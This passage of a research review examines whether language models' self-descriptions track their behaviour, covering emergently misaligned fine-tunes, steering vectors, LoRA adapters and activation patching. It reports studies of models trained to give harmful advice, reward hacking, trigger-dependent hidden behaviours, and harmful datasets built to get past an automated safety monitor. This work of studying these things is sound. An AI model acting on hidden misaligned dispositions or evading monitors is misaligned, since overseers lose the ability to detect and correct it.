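The gap is largest for reward hacking, where the flattering self-report was nearly right and the answer about AI agents in general was far too high. Without that evaluation, the average gap would be about 11 points. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the errors was similar, at 25 points for self-reports and 27 for the general question. Asking about AI agents in general therefore removes much of the understatement without making individual predictions more accurate.

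The two questions may invite different kinds of answer. Asked what it would do, a model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and predict exactly 0%, but asked about AI agents in general, it estimates how often something happens. Models could also be hiding what they know. To test this, the researchers borrowed a survey method in which a model reports only how many items on a list it would do. Comparing the counts for lists with and without a sensitive item gives an estimate of how often the model would do it, though no single answer reveals this. On the four evaluations where they tried this, the estimates were unrelated to how the six smaller models behaved.

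Other work has found the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' claims of altruism with their choices and found that they claimed 77.5% altruism on average but showed 65.6%. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that a model favours whichever identity it has at the time. Through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o was not told what it was, the model paired good words with "GPT" and "Gemini" about equally. It favoured GPT in 94% of pairings after one line identified it as ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. It showed the same preference for an invented model name once it took the name for its own.

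### What changes when the model is misaligned

A model that describes itself from general knowledge of AI assistants, with a flattering bias, should call itself aligned. This fits the inverted-persona models of Weckauff and colleagues, which gave harmful advice but always identified with the aligned system. On this view, fine-tuning changed their behaviour but left their usual self-description largely in place. This explanation is incomplete, because the models rated themselves somewhat worse than the original model rated itself.

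The coherent-persona models identified with the misaligned system in nearly every trial, and the GPT-4.1 models that Vaugrante and colleagues trained on wrong trivia answers rated themselves far worse than the original models did. These results are much harder to explain as descriptions of AI assistants in general. Ordinary models give nearly interchangeable accounts of themselves, so something about these models' particular training must have affected how they describe themselves.

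Fine-tuning may have given the model a more negative picture of AI systems in general. Or it may have changed only which character "you" refers to, which is persona inference. Lehr and colleagues found that one line of text was enough to move a model's favourable associations from one identity to another, which shows how easily the second kind of change can happen.

*The Quine Test* suggests that models describe an assigned character better than their usual one. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves. Other models then followed these descriptions while answering 110 questions with two options, such as whether a headline should give a rounded figure or the exact one. On average, following a description did not bring a model's choices any closer to those of the model that wrote it. But when the researchers first gave the writing model a short policy,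 for example one that favoured caution and human oversight, the self-description it then wrote moved other models towards its choices almost as much as the policy itself did (0.185 against 0.198 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The author had the policy in its prompt and could have paraphrased it, but a misaligned model has no such text to copy. If a normal model given the misaligned model's self-description gave harmful answers on the same topics and at similar rates, the description would contain real detail about the character. The researchers would need to compare it with a stock description of an evil AI, which might produce the same results.

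### Running the controls on misaligned models

Nobody appears to have published these controls for models that call themselves misaligned. The first change needed would be to ask each model to rate AI agents in general on the same scales it used for itself. Because ordinary models rate themselves too favorably, the two ratings would probably differ before any harmful training, so researchers should compare how much that training changes each one.

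For example, suppose that the original model scores itself at 0.04 and AI agents in general at 0.15, where higher means more misaligned, and that harmful training raises its self-rating to 0.67. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Change in rating of itself | New rating of AI agents in general | Change in that rating | Change specific to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | +0.63 | 0.70 | +0.55 | +0.08 |
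| Case B | +0.63 | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.58 |

In case A, almost all of the change is a more negative view of AI in general. In case B, the model describes itself differently from AI in general, which would be evidence against the explanation that it is drawing on general knowledge about AI but would be consistent with either persona inference or privileged access.

Case A would be harder to interpret than it looks, because a model might detect its own disposition and assume others share it. Something similar happened in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), where models with a thought artificially inserted into their activations often reported one in another model about as readily as in themselves. The nearest existing evidence on misaligned models is also ambiguous. Weckauff and colleagues asked their six fine-tuned Qwen models to rate the harmfulness of an AI system's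 answers from 1 to 5. The model trained on risky financial advice typically rated the most harmless answers about 2 points too high. It may have come to expect harm from AI systems, or its idea of harm may have changed. All six raters were fine-tuned, so there is no baseline for judging how much of the error came from training.

Researchers could test persona inference with a second generic question, asking the original model how often "a misaligned AI" would give harmful answers on each of several topics. They could then compare its predictions with the fine-tuned model's predictions about itself. If both predicted the fine-tuned model's behaviour equally well, the fine-tuned model's self-description would contain nothing beyond the popular image of a bad AI. Researchers would have to measure behaviour from all of a model's answers, not just the most harmful of every ten. They could then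 use noise ceilings to check whether the differences between topics were large enough to predict.

The other models in the comparison should also be misaligned. An average of ordinary assistants would poorly predict the behaviour of a model that recommends robbing a bank, so it would be too easy to beat. The six Qwen models would make a reasonable group. Researchers could score each model's predictions against its own behaviour and against that of the other five. If the predictions matched its own behaviour better, this would show that its self-description reflects more than misalignment in general, but the match could still come from the character its own training data implied.

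An outside analyst who reads that data would help separate the last two explanations. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Forecasting* that predicting a model's behaviour from its training data is possible but difficult. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether each of 16 kinds of bad behaviour increased. They then scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Of the leading models that they simply prompted for forecasts, the best scored 0.653. The best forecaster overall combined an AI auditor's reading of the data with a formula fitted to earlier results, and scored 0.801.

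The models also forecast the effects of the training on themselves, scoring 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. They made these forecasts before the fine-tuning, so the score doesn't show what a model knows about itself afterwards. The models were also weaker than the leading models that forecast the effects from outside, which could explain part of their poor score.

Chen and colleagues wrote their harmful datasets to get past an automated safety monitor, so the harm was harder to spot than in openly bad medical advice. The prompted forecasters scored low, and a misaligned model could beat them just because they had missed the pattern. A stricter test would compare the model's self-report with that of a forecaster trained on many earlier fine-tuning runs, which would detect what the data contain and predict how such data usually change a model.

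## Do self-descriptions follow when behaviour changes?

Another way to find the source of a self-description is to change the model's behaviour, without training it on any statement about itself, and then ask it to describe itself again. If harmful fine-tuning stores a label such as "misaligned" in the model, later training that changes only its answers should leave the label in place, and the model should keep describing itself that way. Similarly, someone who learned at school that they are bad at maths may keep saying so long after they have improved. If the model instead works out each self-report from whatever currently produces its behaviour, the report should change along with the behaviour.

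Binder and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o. They took a version they had already trained to predict properties of its own answers and fine-tuned it again on another model's answers to ordinary prompts. This second round changed how GPT-4o answered but contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, 35.4% of its self-predictions matched its new behaviour and 21.7% matched its old behaviour, although all its training in self-prediction had described the old behaviour. A model that had memorised facts about itself should have matched the old behaviour more often.

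Self-simulation would explain this result, since a change in a model's answers would automatically change the answers it simulates. The experiment by Naphade and colleagues also fits this explanation, since their model could name its new first words after training that had only taught it to use them. In both cases, though, the model's prediction is very close to the behaviour itself. It is less clear that a model's self-descriptions would track changes in a broad tendency, such as how often it gives harmful advice.

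### Training a model on explanations of its old behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens when the examples that teach a model to describe itself are out of date. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and asked it how a cue in the prompt affected its answer. In one task, the cue was a hint such as "Hint: A" on a multiple-choice exam question. In another, it was an instruction framing a Reddit post whose writer asks if they behaved badly, and in the third, it was a role for the user, such as sex-education teacher, that might affect whether the model refused a request.

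The researchers removed each cue, recorded what the model then answered, and wrote the result up as an explanation, such as "the response would change to B". Before training, the model gave the right explanation only 14 to 18% of the time, even with worked examples in its prompt. They then trained it to reduce this quantity, averaged over many examples:

loss = −log p(correct explanation) + λ × KL(original model's answers ‖ current model's answers)

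The first term falls as the model gives more probability to the correct explanation of the original model's behaviour. The second is a behavioural regulariser, a penalty for moving away from the original model's ordinary answers. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model chose A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the current model chooses A 90% and B 10%, the divergence is about 0.31. If the probabilities haven't changed, it is zero. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

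Training a model to explain its answers changes the same weights that produce them, so a penalty was used to limit drift in the answers. It reduced the drift but did not eliminate it, and the trained model answered some questions differently from the original. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. The correct explanation for the original model is that its answer would change to B without the hint, while the correct explanation for the trained model is that its answer would stay at B. The Orig score is the share of explanations that are correct for the original model, and the Self score is the share that are correct for the trained model.

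On new exam questions, the trained model scored about 88% on Self and 78.5% on Orig. The scores can differ only on questions where the correct explanations disagree. On those questions, the model's explanations favoured its current behaviour 79% of the time in the exam task, 82% in the Reddit task and 63% in the refusal task. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They found the same gap on the exam task in four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

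When the model was trained without the penalty, its explanations instead fitted the original model better than the current one. It had also drifted much further from the original. By the end of training, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original's on about 54% of training questions, compared with about 86% for the model trained with the penalty.

The trained model might have scored well on itself only because its behaviour had become easier to explain. To check, the researchers took a fresh copy of the original Qwen and trained it, by the same procedure, on the trained model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten points less often than the trained model explained itself. It did worse even though it had trained on correct explanations of the trained model's current behaviour, which the trained model had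 never seen. Because the copy began as the same model, this comes close to the near-copy control that Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction test lacked. For answers to single questions, the result is strong evidence of privileged access.

The researchers also looked for a connection inside the model using activation patching, which copies activations from the processing of one text into the processing of another. They paired exam questions that contained the same hint, choosing pairs where removing the hint changed the model's answer to only one of the questions. They copied activations at one layer and one text position at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the model's answer, and separately its explanation, towards those of the question the activations came from. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without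 it, and 0.20 in the original. Places in the network that mattered more for the answer also tended to matter more for the explanation, and training with the penalty strengthened this link.

The link is incomplete, however. An explanation also depends on what the model would answer without the hint. When the researchers used that answer as the behaviour, the correlation appeared only when they copied from questions where the hint mattered into questions where it didn't. They can't explain this asymmetry.

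### When the explanations keep up

Guo and colleagues suspected that the coupling between a model's explanations and its behaviour depends on whether the training explanations remain mostly true of the model as it changes. A plausible reason is that a model can get the right explanation by reusing the computation behind its answer, and training rewards this shortcut only if the explanations usually match its behaviour.

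In a direct test, the training explanations were rewritten at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. The model's own explanations followed its new behaviour when at least 70% matched. At 60% or below, it became poor at explaining both its old and its new behaviour. Its answers stayed about equally far from the original model's throughout, so the match between the training explanations and its current behaviour mattered more than its similarity to the original model.

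They also replaced Qwen's training explanations with ones that described Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while still penalising drift from Qwen's answers. The correct explanations for the two models agreed on only 53% of questions. Even when all the training explanations described Llama, Qwen's explanations fitted its own current behaviour better than Llama's, although the Self score fell from 88% to 69%. Simple imitation can't easily account for this, because a model that imitated its training explanations well would have described Llama.

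An agreement of 53% is well below the 70% threshold, which suggests that the threshold isn't general. The researchers had found the threshold using a learning rate five times higher than usual, because wrong explanations did little damage at the usual rate. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from the explanations it was learning, but the gap between Self and Orig grew, contrary to their hypothesis.

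The gap also depended on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, it appeared only at a rank of 96 or more (a higher rank allows more varied changes). Like many researchers in this area, Weckauff and colleagues used LoRA to make their misaligned Qwen models. A restricted update may change a model's behaviour without connecting its self-descriptions to that change.

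In a further experiment, the model learned behaviour that it could not have had before. While training it on explanations for exam questions, the researchers also taught it answers to invented science questions, such as which label belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They gave it no explanations for these, but it correctly explained how a hint affected its answers to them 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time for invented questions it had never seen. The model usually followed the hint when a question made no sense, which makes the second figure less impressive. But a full explanation also had to name the answer the model would have chosen without the hint. That choice was nearly random, so the model would not have known it from general knowledge.

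The researchers then mixed in more realistic material, using ordinary chat conversations or warm, empathetic replies for the exam task and web text or blunt refusals for the refusal task. The warm replies are the closest to emergent misalignment, since they make a model more sycophantic as a side effect. In all four cases, the model's explanations changed to match its new behaviour. However, explanation training continued alongside the other training. The results show that a model can keep its explanations up to date while it is still being trained to give them, but not that it would keep this ability after a later round of harmful fine-tuning.

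### A model that describes what it used to be

Blandfort and Pawar got a less encouraging result when they trained models on general tendencies instead of single answers. They used questionnaires covering 151 kinds of behaviour, in which endorsing a behaviour sometimes means answering "yes" and sometimes "no". For each kind, they measured how much more often a model endorsed the behaviour when that meant saying "yes". This difference varies a great deal between models, so it is hard to predict from general knowledge of AI assistants.

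Each training example showed the model a few questions of one kind, asked how many out of 100 like them it would answer with "yes", and gave its own measured rate as the correct reply. After training four models in this way, the researchers measured their behaviour again on 40 kinds of behaviour that they had left out. The table gives the published figures as labelled:

| Model | How far its behaviour moved | Correlation of predictions with current behaviour | Correlation with behaviour before training |
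|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes its old behaviour. As labelled, though, their figures show this for Qwen, while Llama's predictions fit its current behaviour better. If the labels of the two correlation columns were swapped, the description would fit Llama instead of Qwen. Either way, one of the four models partly described its old behaviour, one described its new behaviour, and two changed too little to show which they were describing, so only one model provides evidence that self-descriptions become outdated.

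Blandfort and Pawar describe a fixed-point problem. Teaching a model about its behaviour changes that behaviour, so what it was taught may be out of date by the time it has learned it. Repeating the process would help only if each round changed the model less than the one before.

The gains from training were also narrow. After the same training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour on the demographic bias evaluation rose by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. That leaves a gain of about 0.29 that could be specific to Gemma. On exam knowledge and sycophancy, the researchers found no consistent gain across the four models.

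They then trained models on 30,000 questions like Binder and colleagues', each about a property of a single answer. The table shows accuracy on new questions of this kind and the average correlation between self-reported and measured rates in the behavioural evaluations:

| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after | Correlation for self-reported rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
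| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four became much better at predicting what they would say next, but hardly any better at describing how they tend to behave.

### Single answers and general tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis that would also reconcile their results with those of Guo and colleagues. When a model reads an exam question, it already computes much of what it needs to answer it, so training only has to connect the explanation to that computation. But a model never computes its rate of a behaviour across many situations while processing any one text. Training can therefore only store a number for each kind of question, and that number becomes outdated when the behaviour changes. They suggest checking whether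 an open model's activations contain its own rates.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a similar divide in a small study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Agarwal fine-tuned the model on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, using prompts that never mentioned a ban. When asked what it would put in a dish, the model left out all five ingredients 4% of the time before training and about 90% of the time afterwards. Its statements about which ingredients it would personally use matched its recipes 87.8% of the time, while always guessing its usual choice for each ingredient would have scored 77.4%. But when Agarwal asked which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of only 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. The model's answers about particular dishes had followed the change in its behaviour,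 but it had become worse at stating the general rule.

This study has a serious confound, because the training taught the model not to write the names of these ingredients. When asked what a professional chef would use in a traditional version of the dish, the model mentioned at least one of them 36% of the time, down from 93%. It may have failed to list the ingredients it avoids because that requires writing their names. Saying which ingredients it would use is also very close to writing the recipe, just as predicting the second letter of an answer is close to giving the answer.

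Regularisation could explain some of the difference between the two larger studies. Guo and colleagues penalised drift, which kept most of their explanations true, whereas Blandfort and Pawar used ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues also took most of their training answers from the model before training, reasoning that small updates would preserve much of its behaviour. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this works only while those answers stay mostly correct. But limiting drift is probably not enough, because Gemma's behaviour hardly changed in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment and the model still gained little general self-knowledge.

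Researchers could combine the two designs by training a model on its own rates with a penalty on drift, then scoring its predictions only on the kinds of question where its behaviour had changed. If the predictions still matched the old rates, regularisation would not be the explanation.

### Misaligned, then realigned

"I am misaligned" describes a tendency across many situations, so it is more like a rate than an answer to an exam question. Guo and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a misaligned model would keep this description up to date. The researchers did not test misaligned models, and they leave open whether explanations would stay faithful if a model learned to deceive. If Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis is right, the description is a stored association that might persist after the behaviour changes.

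The GPT-4.1 models that Vaugrante and colleagues realigned rated themselves as less harmful afterwards, which counts against a permanent label. But persona inference predicts this improvement too, because the models were trained on correct answers, which suggest a trustworthy character. The second round of training in Binder and colleagues' experiment instead used another model's answers to ordinary prompts, which reveal little about the character behind them.

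Evidence from models' internal features supports such a shift in persona. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on correct data. The features that had contributed most to its misalignment became less active. If those features also influence how a model describes itself, its self-description would improve for the same reason as its behaviour.

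The kind of aligned data also seems to matter little. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers made Qwen2.5 14B Instruct misaligned with 12 kinds of bad data, then realigned each version with 12 kinds of good data. Most kinds of good data left little misalignment, whether or not they were related to the original bad data. The pattern was the same in a Llama and an OLMo model. This fits the idea that any good conduct counts as evidence of a good character, but the experiment measured behaviour, not self-description.

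Some of these changes may be shallower than a change of character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out superficial differences in the data without changing its meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models. If superficial features of the data can change behaviour this easily, they might change self-ratings too.

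Introspection and persona inference both predict that a model's self-description will improve after realignment, so a test needs cases where they predict different amounts of improvement. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60% of medical questions and 60% of financial ones, and realignment on secure code reduces these rates to 10% and 50%. A model that can introspect on its dispositions should report a large improvement on medicine and a small one on finance. A model that inferred only a general shift towards a better character would have no reason to report this difference, and an outsider who had read only the code would have no reason to expect it. If the realignment data were medical advice, the test could not distinguish the two explanations, because anyone could guess that the model had improved most on medicine.

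Researchers could gather further evidence by measuring behaviour and self-description at many points during realignment, instead of only at the end. A self-description that lagged well behind the behaviour would suggest a stored label, while one that improved first would suggest that the model was responding to what the new data implied about its character. In the smallest GPT-4.1 trivia model, the self-description had largely recovered by the end of realignment, but the behaviour had not. Without earlier measurements, researchers cannot tell whether the behaviour was still catching up.

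## Do the behaviour and the self-description come from the same internal cause?

When a model's self-description changes along with its behaviour, one internal state may have produced both, or training may have changed two separate things that happen to agree. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which. Guo and colleagues did this for single exam questions and found that copying activations between texts tended to shift a model's answer and its explanation together. For lasting dispositions, most of the evidence comes from small fine-tunes whose effects are easier to trace.

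### Fine-tuning as a single added vector

Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model frozen and trains a small addition to it, the adapter. At many points, a model multiplies an input x by a large grid of weights W. LoRA adds the product of two much narrower grids, B and A:

output = (W + (α/r) × BA) x

Training changes only A and B. The rank, r, sets how narrow they are, and α sets the strength of the addition. At rank 1, A and B are each a single list of numbers. The model multiplies A by the input to get one number, then adds B to the output, scaled by that number. The adapter can therefore change the output only along the direction of B, whatever the text is about. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights, while the rank-1 adapter contains 8,000.

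If the scaling number is also about the same for every text, the adapter does what a steering vector does. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* shows that fine-tuning can end up close to this even when the adapter is able to add vectors in many directions. The researchers used a rank-64 adapter in one layer to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 12B to always choose the risky option in a range of invented situations, or to always choose the safe one. They then recorded what the adapter added while the model read a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along the same line. The fine-tuned model could say whether it was risky or safe, and the original model could do so about as well once the researchers added a single vector trained on the same choices.

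To see what such a vector meant, they converted it directly into the words that it made more likely. For the model trained to play safe, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". They suggest that Gemma already used a general representation of the trait in many tasks, and that fine-tuning steered the model towards it. The model's choices and its self-description would then change together because both draw on that representation.

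In one of the results that Lindsey cites as evidence of privileged access, a model called itself risk-seeking after training that could change only a steering vector. A simpler explanation is that the vector may have strengthened the idea of risk everywhere, including in the model's answers about itself.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested whether one vector is also enough for two other behaviours that Betley and colleagues had studied. One was writing insecure code. The other was a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. The researchers trained models on the behaviour alone, then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table shows the share of answers that they classed as self-aware:

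| What training added | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game with "ring" | Game with "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One vector extracted from that adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| One vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single vector did nearly as well as a full set of adapters. But these scores measure only what the models said about themselves, and the researchers chose the best-performing layer for each task. The models did worst on the secret word, a goal that no familiar character has, though this task also used a different model and harder questions.

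The vectors did not transfer between the two behaviours. Bozoukov and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on risky choices and another on insecure code. The risk vectors led to correct answers about insecure code only 18 to 22% of the time, and the code vectors led to correct answers about risk only 10 to 11% of the time. Removing from the risk vectors what they shared with the code vectors hardly changed the self-descriptions. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch on a general self-awareness, and that models may instead adopt self-aware personas specific to each context.

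The lack of transfer would be expected if the vectors carry particular traits, since a preference for gambles should not make a model call its code insecure. Moving a vector between insecure code and bad medical advice would be a more revealing test, because persona inference connects both with malice. The researchers also found almost no similarity between the directions of the risk and code vectors, but this is weak evidence by itself, because *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that even vectors trained on the same task with different random seeds pointed in quite different directions.

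It remains unclear what the vector for risk does. It could strengthen a gambler persona, or a representation of the model's own tendency that the model uses to describe itself. It could also just make words about risk more likely, which would be enough for the model to answer "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" correctly. That wouldn't as easily explain correct answers to other questions, which asked for a rating from 0 to 100.

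A single vector was less successful at making the model aware of a conditional behaviour. The Gemma researchers trained the model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, and it learned to do so almost perfectly. But when asked whether its behaviour depended on a trigger, it did worse than the original model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites this as evidence that self-awareness degrades when a behaviour depends on a trigger. Adapters failed in the same way, so the use of a single vector doesn't fully explain the failure. A misaligned model that behaved badly only in certain situations might be similarly unable to say so.

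### Preferences that common sense can't supply

A model could adopt familiar traits such as malice ready-made, but not the random preferences that Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught GPT-4o. Each of their 100 fictional decision-makers had one kind of choice to make, so that Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators, and five random weights between −100 and 100, one for every feature of the options. The decision-maker picks the option with the higher score:

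score = weight 1 × feature 1 + … + weight 5 × feature 5

Suppose Macbeth weighs only two features, each running from 0 to 1, and gives ceiling height a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of 30 (the numbers are invented). A condo with a ceiling height of 0.9 and light of 0.5 scores −54 + 15 = −39, and one with a ceiling height of 0.2 and light of 0.3 scores −12 + 9 = −3. Macbeth therefore chooses the second condo, which scores higher even though it is darker.

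The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each feature. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the same learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge can't explain the result.

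A further test shows why the preferences had to be random. With decision-makers the models had not trained on, the models' reports correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, probably because common sense guided both. An experiment with ordinary preferences would have found self-descriptions about as accurate without teaching the models anything.

Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may not have introspected. The models were also describing Macbeth's taste in condos rather than their own, so the experiment shows that a model can describe precise, arbitrary traits of a character it has learned. Defenders of persona inference can accept this if they drop the assumption that the character comes from a stereotype.

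Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, which let them examine why Qwen3 32B learned to describe its preferences only after it had learned to act on them. Partway through training, the correlation between its choices and the intended preference weights was already 0.82, but the correlation between its descriptions and its choices was only 0.25. By the end, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though none of the training had asked the model to describe itself.

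The delay is a problem for any account in which one state produces both the behaviour and the self-description from the start, because the two should then improve together. Early in training, the model must have based its choices on information that it couldn't use in its descriptions. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this information was in layers that came too late. They removed the adapters layer by layer and found that the preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the final model than in the version partway through training. If the processes that put information into words come before the layers that hold the preferences, the model can act on the preferences without being able to describe them.

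An experiment on Qwen3 14B supports this explanation. When the researchers trained all 40 layers, the model made good choices but couldn't describe them accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its descriptions became much more accurate. Training only the later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from changing fewer weights.

The delay didn't appear in Google's Gemma 4 31B, where accurate descriptions either developed alongside good choices or didn't develop at all. The early weakness in Qwen's descriptions largely disappeared when the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, though they did this for only one training run. Perhaps the model worked through some imaginary choices and inferred the weights from them. It would then have learned about itself much as Bem thought people do, by observing its own behaviour.

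This could explain why the inverted-persona models behave harmfully but call themselves aligned. Fine-tuning may have stored their harmful disposition in layers that come too late to affect what they say about themselves. Researchers could test this by training only the early layers on insecure code. If the explanation is right, the models should then describe themselves less favourably. The test would also distinguish this explanation from the idea that the models have taken on a hypocritical character, since there is no obvious reason for hypocrisy to depend on which layers were trained.

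### Tracing choices and descriptions through the model

If accurate descriptions come from the same process as the choices, both should depend on the same parts of the model. Activation patching can test this, but it needs a separate run of the model for each group of activations that researchers copy across, which soon becomes impractical in a large model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once:

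1. Run the model on two texts that differ in one detail, such as which of two people gave away a bag, and record the activations.
2. For the second text, calculate how much the answer would change if each activation rose slightly. This is the gradient.
3. Multiply each gradient by the difference between that activation's values in the two runs.

Suppose an activation is 2.0 for one text and 0.5 for the other, and the gradient is 0.3. Copying the activation across should change the answer by about 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Nanda estimates that the method is about 30,000 times faster for a fine-grained search of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. It assumes that effects are proportional to the change in activation, so it works reasonably well for small parts of a model and badly for large ones. Nanda recommends using it to find promising hypotheses, then checking them by other means.

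Atkinson and colleagues used a variant of this method. They turned an adapter up gradually from off to fully on, instead of comparing two texts, and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once while the model made choices and once while it described its preferences, which gave two lists of scores for each model. They calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if there is no overlap. For example, if three parts have scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choosing and 2, 1 and 1 for describing, the similarity is 0.90. If the scores for describing are 0, 1 and 3, the similarity is 0.10.

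To get enough models to compare, the researchers froze two checkpoints of the Qwen3 32B version, one from partway through training and the final one. For each new character, they trained a tiny extra adapter on both. They kept 32 characters for which both models chose well but only the one built on the final checkpoint described its preferences accurately. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Describing depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

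The researchers also checked the estimates by intervening on the adapters. They ranked each adapter's parts by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked parts, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. When the researchers dropped their rules for selecting characters, the difference in similarity fell from 0.26 to 0.21 but did not disappear.

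The 32 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all the accurate models share one base and all the inaccurate ones share another. Any other difference between the bases, such as the final base having trained for three times as long, could have affected every pair. The team avoided this problem by also running a test within a single model, the version from partway through training. They compared 100 characters whose preferences the model described with varying accuracy. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.197, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.375.

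The scores also overlap a lot, so we can't use them to tell whether any one model's description is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence that a model describes itself accurately, but low similarity as weak evidence that it doesn't. They suggest that an accurate model with a low score could be a "correct confabulator", whose descriptions are right but come from an unconnected process.

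### What a shared cause proves

To show that a model's report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and check whether the report changes too. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, point out that the intervention may affect the report by a route that doesn't pass through the state. Fine-tuning on risky choices, for example, might make a model take risks and separately teach it to say that it does. Betley and colleagues had acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether their models' reports came from the learned tendencies or were a second effect of the same training data.

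Morris and Plunkett care whether a model's self-report depends on the state it describes or on stored self-knowledge, because stored self-knowledge may fail in unfamiliar situations, while a report that depends on the state should stay accurate. They recommend changing the state in a way that could produce the right report only through that state. Adding a vector for risk fails this test, because a vector that carries the idea of risk could directly cause the model to talk about risk.

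Atkinson and colleagues found that in the accurate models, the abilities to choose and to describe those choices depended partly on the same weights. There would be no particular reason for this if training had taught the two abilities separately, so the overlap makes it more likely that the descriptions were grounded. But a persona could be the shared cause. If one vector for a reckless character drove both the risk-taking and the description, any test for a shared cause would give a positive result, even though the model had only played a part.

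A vector that makes a model reckless could also make it describe itself falsely, because the description depends on what such a character would say, and a reckless character may believe he is careful. If the character describes himself accurately, one could argue that there is no real difference between introspection and a learned persona, since the vector is the model's disposition and a report caused by it is a report of that disposition. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes the related point that the plausibility of Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection depends on what kind of causal link it requires.

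What could separate the two accounts is a measurement that changes the behaviour without changing the character. Imagine a model that takes risks with money and with its user's health, and calls itself a risk-taker. The accounts predict different results when researchers intervene on its activations:

| Intervention | If the report reads the disposition | If one persona produces both | If training stored a separate label |
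|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the vector behind all the risk-taking | The report changes | The report changes | The report stays the same |
| Make the model careful with money only, leaving its character alone | It reports being careful with money | The report stays the same | The report stays the same |
| Make the character think of itself as careful, leaving its choices alone | The report stays the same | The report changes | The report stays the same |

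The vector experiments and the work by Atkinson and colleagues come closest to the intervention in the top row, which can't distinguish a model reading its own disposition from one playing a persona.

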